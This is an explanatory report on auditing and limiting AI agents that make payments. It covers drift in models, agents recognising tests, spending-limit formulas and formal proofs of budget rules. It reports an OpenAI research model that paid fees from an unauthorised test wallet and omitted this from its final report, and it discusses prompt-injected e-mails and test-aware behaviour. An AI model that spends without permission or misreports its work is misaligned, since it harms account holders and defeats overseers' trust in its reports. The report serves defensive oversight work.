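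In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They sent each endpoint the same one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words or word fragments. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of changing at least once during a 12-month certificate.

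The average hides large differences between providers. Nearly all the suspected changes affected models whose weights are public, mostly at companies that host other developers' models. Chauvin and colleagues found none in 6.9 endpoint-years of tracking OpenAI's 19 endpoints. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, the true rate for OpenAI could be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The method detects changes but doesn't identify them, and some may have been new hardware or software that made no difference to anyone's payments. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, lower costs and infrastructure among providers' reasons for making changes.

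A firm can partly protect itself by choosing a dated version and refusing automatic upgrades. But the provider may still change the filters, the hidden instructions or the routing of requests around that version. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't, so a firm could change its agent's behaviour by moving the same model between the two services. Providers also retire old versions. The firm then has to accept a new model, and the auditor's failure counts apply only to the old version, which the firm can no longer use.

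### Long runs and recognised tests

Audits usually consist of many short runs, because these are cheaper to run and easier to grade, but a working agent may run for much longer. If a purchasing agent keeps one session open all week, by Thursday its input includes the e-mails, replies and decisions of the previous three days. If it wrongly concluded on Monday that a supplier had changed its bank account, the mistake did no harm then because no payment was due, but it is still in the input when an invoice arrives on Thursday. Short runs that each start with an empty session would never produce this situation, however many the audit included.

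Long conversations can also reveal changes in a model whose name has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An auditor who held only short conversations would have had no evidence of that balance in either test.

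Some inputs also reveal to the model that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the share of tests in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that awareness of a test made models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule.

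The effect on an audit depends on how often the agent recognises a test. Suppose the purchasing agent recognises 20.6% of its trials as tests and never fails in those. Of 1,000 clean trials, only 794 are then evidence of how it behaves at work, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.38%. If it recognised 90% of the trials, only 100 would count and the bound would be 3%. The auditor can't easily find out which case applies, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Tests are easy to recognise if the supplier is called Test Supplier Ltd and all its prices are round numbers. Using copies of the firm's real orders and correspondence should make them harder to recognise.

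### OpenAI's test-wallet case

A missing resource can affect an agent's behaviour as much as a hostile page can. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a prototype of a crypto trading app. Its task included deploying contracts on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where each deployment requires a network fee in test tokens. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that the task allowed the model to deploy contracts if it couldn't find existing ones. But according to OpenAI's misalignment report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had supplied no funds and had not given the model permission to spend from an account it found itself.

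The model tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use, completed the task and left the spending out of its final report. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that OpenAI found the incident 91 days later, on 25 September, while auditing earlier runs.

The tokens had almost no value, and the wallet lost only the network fees. The model's recorded reasoning included that lack of value as a reason to go ahead. OpenAI concluded that a model can replace an account holder's permission with its own judgement about likely harm. That judgement was roughly correct here, which makes the case more useful to an auditor. A model that reasons this way might also treat a $30 charge to another department's card as harmless.

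The purchasing agent might face a similar situation if it has spent the week's $5,000 and the office manager insists on having toner by Friday. The agent should report that it can't pay, but an auditor whose sandbox always contains enough money will never find out whether it does. The model's final report also omitted the unauthorised payment, so anyone who graded the run by reading that report would have recorded a completed task. Only the trace or the wallet's balance would have shown the payment.

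This single incident involved a model in internal training, not a product in use. OpenAI says its disclosures don't indicate how often misalignment occurs, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, so auditors can't use the incident to estimate a failure rate. They can still use it to add a test case in which an agent has permission for a task but not the money to finish it.

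### Whether all software has this problem

An engineer might reply that all software depends on its inputs. A payroll program that works for 1,000 employees may fail for the first one born on 29 February. *SoK* traces agent payments back to much older research on delegated payment by software. Firms already audit payroll and payment software and rely on the results.

A tester can divide the inputs of conventional code into cases. The firm's policy engine checks whether a payment exceeds $200 and whether it would take the seven-day total over $5,000, which gives four cases. The code treats a payment of $38 like one of $41, so one test covers both, and a few more cover amounts near the two limits. The tester can read the code to confirm that it checks nothing else.

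Agents are hard to audit mainly because there is no known way to divide natural-language inputs into groups that a few examples can represent. Like an agent, a program that adds two large numbers has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, but a tester who knows how the program works can choose a few examples to represent the rest. Patlan and colleagues used the same core text for their plain injections and their memory attacks, and its success still depended heavily on where it appeared. A single test result would have badly misled an auditor who treated that text as one case.

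*SoK* also attributes the novelty to the combination of autonomous payment with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks written in ordinary language.

Auditors of conventional code miss cases too. In the 2026 smart-contract dataset, 20 of the 68 audited projects were successfully attacked through something an auditor had examined. In those projects, either the auditor applied a known method imperfectly or the code changed after the audit. With the purchasing agent's model, by contrast, nobody can list all the cases to check.

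Human buyers are perhaps a better comparison. Firms employ them even though no one can divide a buyer's possible reactions to e-mails into cases, and fraudsters deceive people with false invoices every day. But accepting an agent on the same terms would require more than an audit before deployment, because firms don't rely on a test at the job interview. They limit what a buyer can sign for and have someone else check the accounts. Agents also differ from human buyers because many firms may use the same model. A page that deceives one agent has a good chance of working on others built on that model, whereas a trick that deceives one human buyer may not work on the next.

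A firm can recover some of the advantages of conventional code by narrowing what the agent reads. If suppliers send prices in a fixed form, with fields for the item, quantity and price, ordinary software can reject anything else before the model sees it. This leaves less room for a hostile instruction and gives the auditor a more manageable set of inputs to test. It also makes the process less flexible. A supplier has nowhere to explain that an item is out of stock and suggest another, so someone at the firm has to deal with the order.

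### Retesting and sampling live payments

Defenders of audits reasonably reply that a firm can address much of this by testing the agent again whenever something changes and by sampling its real work to catch what the tests missed.

Someone has to decide which changes call for retesting. AIUC's list starts from the firm's own changes, such as new tools or higher limits. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider repeat its full evaluation if a change shifts results on a set of tests beyond a threshold, alters what the model refuses or gives it a dangerous new ability. Smaller shifts in behaviour would require updated documentation, and any change to the hidden instructions, filters, routing or tools would require disclosure within a fixed time. With such notices, the firm could rerun its own payment tests before the next order, which would be quite affordable at roughly one model change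 a year.

The scheme is only a proposal, and until providers adopt something like it, the firm may not know that it needs to retest. It could look for changes itself with drift detection like Chauvin and colleagues', although only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned the necessary data. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers could tune their systems to a fixed set of tests while behaviour changed elsewhere. None of these triggers applies to a supplier's website, which can change overnight without notice to the firm.

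Sampling live payments addresses several of these problems. The sample contains real inputs in their real proportions, so auditors don't need to guess q. The agent also can't detect that it is being tested, because the tasks are real. Sheahan describes finding unknown failures by having models analyse how users respond to an AI system's work. Here, a complaint from an office manager could also reveal such a failure.

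The drawback of reviewing past runs is that it can find fraud late. Suppose a bookkeeper checks ten of the agent's 100 payments each week, chosen at random, and always recognises a bad one. In the example with 2% hostile material, the agent makes 0.6 fraudulent payments a week, so one turns up in the bookkeeper's sample every 17 weeks on average. By then about ten have gone out, worth $2,000 if each was at the cap. In the wallet case, OpenAI did find the incident by reviewing past runs, but 91 days is close to the end of the 110 days that Stripe allows for a card dispute, and far too late if payments are final.

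Checking every payment would shorten the delay to a few days, but it would require much of the labour the agent was supposed to save. It would also miss any fraud that looks like an ordinary purchase, such as paper bought from a real supplier at an inflated price. Even then, the bookkeeper would need to review 1,000 payments without finding a bad one to establish the same 0.3% bound for live inputs that the auditor did for test inputs. At 100 payments a week, that would take ten weeks, and the bound would apply only to the pages, prices and model version of those weeks.

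## Spending limits and the losses they bound

A spending limit works the same way whatever the agent reads, so the firm can calculate the most it could lose before somebody stops the agent. The firm doesn't need to estimate how many attacks will come or how many will succeed. The usual loss may be far below this maximum.

### Types of limit

| Limit | Example for the purchasing agent | What still gets through |
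|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | At most $200 | Any number of smaller bad payments |
| Budget per period | At most $5,000 in any seven days | Bad payments until the budget runs out |
| Frequency limit | At most ten payments an hour | A slow series of bad payments, or a single large one |
| Approved payees | Only 30 listed suppliers | Overpriced or unneeded goods from a listed supplier |
| Expiry | Permission to buy toner ends on Friday | A bad purchase before Friday |
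| Single-use card | One charge of up to $38 at one merchant | A bad purchase at that merchant |

Most of these limits do little on their own. With only the per-payment cap, the agent's usual 100 payments a week could total $20,000, and an agent with only the weekly budget could send a thief the whole $5,000 in one payment.

A list of approved payees is the best protection against the fake verification fee, because the thief's account isn't on it. The list has to identify bank accounts rather than names, or a thief could pose as a listed supplier with new account details. Someone other than the agent has to maintain the list, because a hostile e-mail can make an agent with that power add the thief. The drawback is that the agent can't pay a new supplier until a person has approved it.

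A single-use card combines a cap, one approved payee and an expiry time. A thief who copies the number after the purchase cannot use it. *SoK* recommends narrow permissions like this, tied to a single task, over standing authority to spend from an account. But the agent may be able to request another card for the next bad purchase, so the firm still needs a budget that covers all the cards together.

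### Why limits have to sit outside the model

The firm could tell the agent, in its standing instructions, never to spend more than $5,000 a week. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a framework for limiting what agents consume, calls this soft enforcement and cites earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in the prompt. In hard enforcement, a separate program updates the total after each action and halts the agent once the total reaches the limit, whatever the model does.

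A limit in the instructions is also open to prompt injection. A hostile e-mail claiming that the finance department has raised the weekly budget to $50,000 might mislead the model, but it has no effect on code that only adds up payments. Even without an attack, the model would need a record of every payment from the past seven days, and it may lose that record when a session ends.

Fireblocks, a company that provides wallets for digital assets, says in its documentation that its payment agent for x402 has no spending limit in its own code. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks checks the request against the customer's rules. The company says these rules hold even if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent. That protection is lost if the agent can log in and change the rules, so Fireblocks recommends that two people approve every change.

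### Reserving money and then settling

To enforce a budget, the engine has to count payments that are still under way as well as those that have settled. The procedure has six steps:

1. The agent sends a request with the amount, the payee and a unique identifier. If the engine has already handled that identifier, it returns its earlier answer and goes no further.
2. The engine adds up everything settled or reserved in the past seven days.
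3. It checks the new amount against the cap and adds it to the total. If either limit would be broken, it refuses.
4. If the payment fits, the engine records a reservation for the amount. It carries out steps 2 to 4 as one operation, so that no other request can come in between.
5. The signer releases the payment.
6. When the payment settles, the engine replaces the reservation with the actual amount. If the payment definitely fails, it removes the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps it.

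Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $4,700 in the past seven days and asks to pay $150. The engine reserves the money, which brings the total to $4,850. A moment later the agent asks to pay another $180. The engine refuses because the total would be $5,030, even though only $4,700 has settled. The first supplier then adds delivery and charges $162, so the engine records a total of $4,862. If that supplier had cancelled the order instead, the total would have gone back to $4,700 and the agent could have made the second payment.

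The identifier protects against a common fault in which the connection drops after the engine has approved a payment, and the agent, which has no confirmation that its request succeeded, sends it again. *APEX*, an experimental payment system for agents (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026), returns the original result when a request arrives again with the same identifier, so the retry doesn't cause a second payment.

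The delivery charge in the example shows that spending can still exceed the amount reserved. If suppliers can charge up to 20% more than the authorised amount, reservations that total $5,000 could settle at $6,000. The engine can prevent this by reserving the highest possible charge, $180 for a $150 order, and releasing what the supplier doesn't take.

### The most the firm can lose before it reacts

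Let T be the response time, from the first bad payment until the agent can no longer pay. It includes the time somebody needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the stop take effect. Let B be the budget and W the period it covers, and let ⌈T/W⌉ be T divided by W, rounded up to a whole number.

If the budget starts afresh at fixed times, the worst-case loss is:

B × (⌈T/W⌉ + 1)

The extra 1 accounts for spending on both sides of a reset. If the purchasing agent's budget restarted at midnight every Sunday, a thief could take $5,000 at 11:55 pm and another $5,000 at 12:05 am, so the loss would be $10,000 with a response time of ten minutes. In general, an interval of length T can overlap at most ⌈T/W⌉ + 1 of the fixed periods, and the agent can spend up to B in each.

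With a rolling budget, such as the firm's $5,000 in any seven days, the worst case is:

B × ⌈T/W⌉

This is because the response time divides into ⌈T/W⌉ pieces, none longer than W. Each piece fits inside a single seven-day window, so the agent can spend at most B in it, and there is no reset for a thief to exploit.

A third design is the token bucket, which engineers also use to limit traffic on computer networks. (The name has nothing to do with crypto tokens.) The agent has an allowance that can hold at most b dollars and refills at a steady rate r until it is full. Each payment uses up part of the allowance, and the engine refuses any payment larger than what is left. The most the agent can spend is a full allowance plus whatever flows in during the response time:

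b + r × T

If b is $800 and r is $600 a day, the agent can spend at most $800 + 7 × $600 = $5,000 in any seven days, the same as under the rolling budget. But the two designs differ greatly when someone reacts quickly:

| Response time | Budget that resets weekly | Budget for any seven days | Bucket of $800, refilled at $600 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10,000 | $5,000 | $825 |
| 3 days | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,600 |
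| 10 days | $15,000 | $10,000 | $6,800 |
| 28 days | $25,000 | $20,000 | $17,600 |

The bucket is less convenient on busy days. After four payments of $200 in a row, the agent would have to wait eight hours for enough allowance to make a fifth. A firm that buys most of its supplies on Mondays would need a larger bucket, and its worst-case loss in the first hour would rise by the same amount.

The agent can spend the whole $5,000 in minutes by making 25 payments of $200. A limit of ten payments an hour would cap the first hour's loss at $2,000. But the agent could pay out another $2,000 an hour later and the last $1,000 an hour after that, so the limit helps only if a person or a monitor reacts within about two hours. The limit also has to apply to any 60-minute period, because if the count restarted on the hour, a thief could take $4,000 between 9:59 and 10:01.

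In the worst case, none of the budget is in use when the attack begins. In a normal week the agent has already spent about $4,000 on real supplies, so a thief could take only $1,000 at once. After that, about $571 would become available each day as older payments dropped out of the seven-day window, and the total loss after three days would be about $2,700. The full $5,000 is available after a week without purchases, for example when the office has been closed for a holiday and nobody has been there to notice a problem.

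All three formulas grow with T, so a fraud that nobody detects can still cause large losses. Over a year, the firm's rolling budget would allow 53 × $5,000 = $265,000. A thief who stayed within the usual slack of $1,000 a week could take about $52,000 without causing a refusal.

### Several agents and one budget

If the firm adds nine more purchasing agents, each with its own weekly limit of $5,000, the ten agents could spend $50,000 in a week without any exceeding its limit. If they all use the same model, one hostile page could mislead all ten in a morning.

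Ye and Tan propose a rule for agents that delegate work to other agents: the budgets they hand out may not add up to more than their own. They also suggest holding back 10–15% for unexpected costs and returning unspent money to a common pool. In their test, a program enforced the rule when it allocated budgets to three agents working together on research, and there were no violations in 50 trials.

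If a firm splits a $5,000 budget into $500 for each of ten agents, one may have to stop while the others have money to spare. A single pool avoids that, but one misled agent could empty it. The firm can combine the two by allowing each agent up to $1,500 and all ten together up to $5,000. Every request then has to go through the same ledger, because separate ledgers could each approve a payment from the same last $200.

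The shared limit should apply to the owner of the money. If each agent had only its own limit, an agent with permission to start helpers could multiply its budget by starting more of them.

### Costs known only afterwards

An agent knows the price of a box of paper before buying it, but may learn the cost of computing time or language model calls only when the work is finished. Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two of a team's four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. The system had no budget or stop condition, and the agents ran for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed. A budget of $500 a day, reset at midnight, would have limited the loss to at most $6,000, since eleven days can span twelve calendar dates.

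Even that figure assumes that the cost of each action is known before the program allows it. Language models process text in units called tokens, and a provider reports how many a call used only after the call returns. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program halted it, because the program could only prevent further calls.

If no single action can cost more than m, a program that stops the agent once it reaches B can overshoot by almost m. If k actions are under way at the same time, the bound becomes:

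B + k × m

Suppose the purchasing agent rents computing time in jobs that cost up to $200 each and can run four at once. It could then spend almost $5,800 on a $5,000 budget. To prevent this, the engine can reserve the full $200 before each job starts. The agent will sometimes have to wait because money is reserved for a job that ends up costing less. Ye and Tan suggest a similar method for calls to a model, where a limit on the length of the answer bounds the cost of each call.

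### Wallets with limits built in

A firm can get most of these limits from a wallet provider. Fireblocks lets customers cap each payment and the total per hour or day, restrict the assets and addresses an agent can pay, and require a person's approval above a chosen amount. The customer has to set these rules. Fireblocks warns that without them, an agent with money in its wallet pays whatever the merchant asks.

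Fireblocks also treats the wallet's balance as a limit, since an agent can't spend money its wallet doesn't hold. It advises customers to give each agent a separate wallet, keep little in it and top it up on a schedule. A low balance protects the firm even if a rule is badly written. But a wallet that refills to a set balance works like a budget that resets, because a thief can empty it again after each refill. If the purchasing agent's wallet refilled to $1,200 every day, a thief could take up to $4,800 in three days, from the starting balance and three refills.

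Under Cloudflare's planned system, a firm's main wallet will fund separate wallets for its agents. The owner will be able to set spending caps, approved merchants and a weekly budget for each agent, and an agent that runs out can ask for more, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls*. InfoQ points out that the controls apply to single payments and leave sequences of payments to the customer's own software. The weekly budgets would limit the total cost of a sequence, but they wouldn't detect, for example, that an agent had bought the same data from three sellers.

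ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, doesn't limit spending, although some sources list it among the ways to do so. *SoK* credits it with spending limits, wallet allowances and a way to revoke an agent's authority, but the standard's text doesn't support this. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis's *ERC-8004* (2025) proposed three public registries, which record agents' identities, feedback from their clients and the results of outside checks on their work. It expressly left out payments. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, also leaves them out and contains no spending limit. The registries might help a purchasing agent choose a supplier with a good record, but the standard wouldn't enforce a firm's $200 cap.

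### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 in crypto tokens but sent its entire holding of 52.4 million tokens instead. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had been experimenting with the agent, which ran on OpenClaw. He describes the incident, as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Pash gave the agent a social media account and a wallet with $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people who asked for money. One of them asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency, to treat an uncle's tetanus.

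Estimates of the loss range from about $250,000 to about $450,000. The lower figure appears in a post by the agent that ForkLog (2026) quotes and in Sikder (2026), *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* both give about $441,000, and Pash's own figure is about $450,000. Some of the difference may come from when the tokens were valued, since ForkLog reports that their price had risen enough by the time of writing to make them worth $440,000.

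All these figures multiply the number of tokens by the market price, which nobody selling so many could have got. The market had too few buyers, so the recipient got only around $40,000 by selling them all within about 15 minutes. That is probably a better measure of what the agent could have raised by selling at once. Publicity from the mistake then increased trading in the token, which earned the agent fees that an ordinary firm couldn't expect after a mistaken payment. Pash says the agent's wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

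The cause is also in dispute. According to pashpashpash, the agent's session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. In the new session, the agent read its old conversations and picked up its habit of giving money away, but it didn't recover the information that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, then checked its balance and mistook the whole amount for the new purchase.

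A user on X suggested instead that the agent had misread the decimal point in a reply from another program and sent 1,000 times too much. ChainCatcher puts the intended amount at about 52,439 tokens and the amount sent at 52,439,283. Pash's explanation seems more likely because the transfer emptied the wallet, and a misplaced decimal point would have matched the agent's entire holding only by coincidence. But Pash built the agent, and no independent investigation has confirmed his account.

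The firm doesn't need to settle this to choose a limit. A cap of $500 per payment, enforced where the wallet signs transactions, would have stopped the transfer under either explanation, and so would a daily budget of a few thousand dollars. A list of approved payees would have stopped it too, but it would also have blocked all the agent's intended gifts, which went to strangers. A frequency limit would not have helped, since the agent made only one payment. Keeping a small balance would also have failed, because the strangers who created the token had put most of the money into the wallet. An owner who relies on a low balance has to move unexpected deposits somewhere else.

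But a cap in dollars isn't easy to apply to such a token. The engine receives a request to send 52,439,283 units and must determine their value. A cap of 100,000 tokens would avoid this step, and it would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the actual one. At SolanaFloor's valuation, 100,000 tokens were worth about $840. If the price rose tenfold, the cap would allow about $8,400, so someone would have to keep adjusting it.

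Whether the engine or a person does the conversion, the price has to come from a source that neither the agent nor an attacker can influence. If an attacker could make the engine's price source report a thousandth of the true value, a payment of the whole holding would look like $441 and pass under a $500 cap. This is a realistic risk because small trades can move the price of a thinly traded token. The engine could use the highest recent price from several independent markets and block the payment when it can't get one. A firm that pays in dollars or an established stablecoin largely avoids the problem.

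### What refused payments cost

Tight limits also stop payments the firm wants. In an experiment from April 2026, Uddin and colleagues compared APEX without limits to APEX with limits of $10 per request and $100 a day. A script, rather than a working agent, sent requests to buy data at $10 each. The payments imitated UPI, India's instant payment system, but no money moved and no bank took part.

Uddin and colleagues report that the limits reduced spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400, with a success rate of 52.8% for legitimate requests. The spending totals cover six scenarios, but the whole $150 difference comes from two of them. In the ordinary scenario, each trial consisted of 20 requests at $10 each, so the $100 budget was bound to block half. In a scenario designed to overspend, it blocked five of 15 requests. The saving therefore consists of 15 refused purchases. A budget of zero would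 have reduced spending by 100%, so the reduction alone does not show that the limits helped the buyer, and the experiment did not measure what the data would have been worth.

The success rate is misleading in the other direction. It is the plain average of the rates in all six scenarios, including two attacks with forged or reused proofs of payment, where any success would have been a security failure. Even without limits, the average was only 66.7%. For ordinary requests, the limits cut the success rate from 100% to 50%. The experiment does confirm that the budget held, since no trial spent more than $100. APEX rejected all the forged and reused proofs with and without the limits, so those rejections were not due to the limits.

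Ye and Tan tested how limits affect the quality of agents' work. Agents wrote and corrected code for 70 programming problems, once with a budget and at most three rounds of correction, and once with no budget and up to six rounds. Agents with the budget used 90% fewer tokens on average. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the test could easily have missed a real loss of a few percentage points. The agents with a budget also received regular updates on how much they had left, so the hard limit alone doesn't account for the reduction in tokens.

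The purchasing firm can estimate from its own records how often a budget would block honest purchases. Suppose its payments are independent and have a standard deviation of $40. The total for a week's 100 payments then has a mean of $4,000 and a standard deviation of √100 × $40 = $400. A budget of $5,000 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so honest purchases would exceed it in about 0.6% of weeks, or once in three years. Cutting the budget to $4,400 would reduce the worst-case weekly loss by only $600, and honest purchases would exceed it in about one week out of six. Refusals would probably be more common under either budget because real purchases tend to come in clusters, for example when several people join the firm at once.

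## Formal verification: what can be proved about an agent's payments

A firm can calculate its worst-case loss from its spending limits only if the program that enforces those limits never lets an excess payment through. Tests can't establish this for every sequence of requests an agent might send, but formal verification can, because it proves mathematically that a program meets a stated rule for every possible input.

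### Specification, model and proof

Such a proof requires a specification, which is the rule stated precisely enough for mathematics, and a mathematical description of the program. Engineers call this description a model, or a formal model where people might confuse it with a language model. The proof shows that the formal model satisfies the specification in every case. People can write short proofs by hand, but they usually write proofs about software in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check each step.

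Specifications are harder to write than they look. "At most $5,000 in any seven days" is ambiguous because a payment could count on the day the firm authorises it or the day it settles. Suppose the policy engine uses the authorisation date. The purchasing agent authorises $5,000 of card payments on a Monday, and they settle on Wednesday. The next Monday, those payments no longer count, so the agent authorises another $5,000, which settles on Tuesday. Both authorisations comply with the limit, yet $10,000 leaves the firm's account in the seven days from Wednesday to Tuesday. A proof that the engine enforces the limit on authorisations would be correct, but it would not cover settlements.

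Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will follow a rule like this. The proof would have to cover how billions of numbers inside the model interact for every text it could receive. Many of the rules a firm cares about also have no precise form. To prove that an agent buys only what the office needs, somebody would first have to define "needs" mathematically, and faster computers wouldn't help with that. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted because nobody can guarantee its decisions in advance. It recommends applying controls at the point where the model calls tools. AWS sells such controls, but the results of injection tests support its argument.

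The policy engine is much easier to prove things about because it is a small program, it receives a structured request instead of free text, and its budget rule is arithmetic. The proof can assume that the agent may make any request, in any order, including any that a thief would want. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for software that runs agents, starts from the same principle that an agent may change what it can ask for, but not what it has authority to do.

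### A proof of the budget rule

Let B be the budget and s the total that the agent has spent or reserved in the past seven days. The agent requests a payment of p, which can't be negative. The engine admits the payment only if

s + p ≤ B

and, in the same indivisible step, changes the total from s to s + p. Otherwise it refuses the payment and leaves s alone.

The claim is that s never exceeds B. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim is true at the start and that no single step can make it false.

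At the start s is 0, which is no more than B. Now suppose that s ≤ B at some later moment, and consider everything that could happen next:

- The engine admits a payment. The new total is s + p, and the check has just established that this is at most B.
- The engine refuses a payment. The total stays the same.
- A payment settles for no more than its reserved amount, fails, or becomes more than seven days old. The total falls or stays the same.

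Nothing else changes s, so the total is still within B after any number of steps.

The proof doesn't depend on web pages, e-mails or the agent's reasons, so a shift in inputs doesn't weaken it. An agent that passed its audit on benign pages and now reads malicious ones will still stay within the budget. Trials without a failure only give an upper bound on the failure rate, whereas the proof rules out every failure as long as its assumptions hold.

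Like an audit, a proof applies to a particular version, and a change to the code, the rule or an assumption can invalidate it. Suppose a programmer later lets the agent enter refunds as negative payments. A request for −$3,000 would pass the check and lower s by $3,000, even if no money came back, and the agent could then spend $8,000 in a week. s would still never exceed $5,000, but it would no longer equal the amount the firm had spent. A complete specification must therefore also require that s is never less than the real spending, and the new code would not meet that requirement.

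### Two payments at once

Suppose the agent has spent $4,900 and sends two requests for $100 at the same moment. An engine that handles them one at a time approves one, bringing the total to $5,000, and refuses the other.

But a programmer might have written the check and the update as separate steps. Both requests then read a total of $4,900, both pass the check, and the firm spends $5,100. If each request also writes the total it calculated to the ledger, both write $5,000, so the records look correct. The induction fails at the admission step because the total the engine checked is no longer the total it adds the payment to. With 50 simultaneous requests for $100, spending could reach $9,900.

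The usual remedy is a lock, which makes each request wait until the engine has finished the previous one. A firm can lose this protection without editing any code. If it starts a second copy of the engine to handle more traffic, and each copy has its own lock and total, the assumption behind the proof is false.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the fault with real calls to a language model. Three agents working at the same time shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a call that cost 23. Without a lock, all three passed the check and spent a total of 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation before each call, none of 30 trials exceeded the budget. Khan ran the model at a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so 30 trials provide little more evidence than one. But one overspend is enough to demonstrate the fault, and the case for the lock depends on the arithmetic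 rather than the number of trials.

### A budget that code cannot copy

Khan also collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran over budget, all from public reports about 21 software projects. The overruns were on bills for calls to language models, not on purchases. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Developers often fixed the faults within days, but Khan found no case in which they did so before a user had paid for an overrun. The incidents show that the problem recurs, but not how common it is, because Khan searched for projects with such reports.

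Khan's safeguard is a library for Rust, a programming language with strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of data. A program can use each budget value only once. Spending from a budget uses it up and returns a new one with the remainder, and splitting a budget between two helpers also uses up the original. If a programmer tries to copy a budget or give the same one to two helpers, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects the code, so the faulty program never runs.

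Ordinary code, not the compiler, compares the cost with the budget while the program runs, as in any spending limit. In Khan's tests, a correctly locked counter in Python worked as well as the library, and for a single agent so did a four-line counter. The library's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock, which is useful because programmers do forget, but it doesn't make the cap stronger.

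It can also block every call when the budget is small. When Khan split the 60 units among the three agents, each got 20, but the software reserved 31 units per call to be safe, so it refused all three calls. With 100 units, all three went ahead. The default method of estimating costs reserved about four to six times what the calls actually cost.

The cap also depends on the model's provider reporting usage truthfully, keeping its prices steady and respecting the limit on the length of each answer. Reasoning models can break the last condition, because providers bill for hidden text that the limit doesn't cover. Khan has not proved that the compiled program keeps the properties of the source code, and estimates that the proof would take one person about a year.

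### Cedar and the rules that firms write

Cedar is an AWS language for writing rules about who may do what. Each rule permits or forbids a kind of request. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, says its designers kept it simple enough to translate completely into logical formulas.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS proved properties of Cedar itself. The developers wrote a 1,673-line formal model in Lean and proved seven properties of it, in proofs more than three times as long as the model. One property is that Cedar denies a request if any rule forbids it, whatever the other rules permit. A Cedar rule that forbids payments over $200 would therefore prevail over a forgotten permission to spend $1,000 on furniture, whereas under *AESP* that permission could override the purchasing agent's $200 cap.

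The proofs cover the formal model, but customers run a Rust program that is more than nine times as long. The developers considered the tools for proving Rust code directly not yet good enough, so even in this project, which was designed around proof, they rely on testing to connect the proofs to the program. Every day they send millions of random inputs to both versions and look for differences. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, and random tests of the Rust code uncovered 21 more.

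Cedar also helps a firm check its own rules. An analysis program turns two sets of rules into formulas and searches for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If it proves that no such request exists, the sets are equivalent. In an example from AWS, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited editions. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited editions in orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the analysis reports the new rules as more permissive, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The purchasing firm could use the same method to confirm that a new rule for furniture hadn't loosened the cap on everything else.

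AWS made Cedar rules generally available in its service for agents in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway outside the agent's code checks each tool call that goes through it against these rules. Customers can write rules in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar. Automated reasoning then looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*).

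These checks can catch a rule that makes no sense, but they may miss a valid one that differs from what the firm intended. If the language model turned a $200 cap into $2,000, the rule would still be valid, permitting some payments and blocking others. *AutoCedar* (2026) criticises an earlier translation system for checking general properties rather than each requirement that people had reviewed. Someone at the firm still has to read the rule, which is easier in Cedar than in most programming languages.

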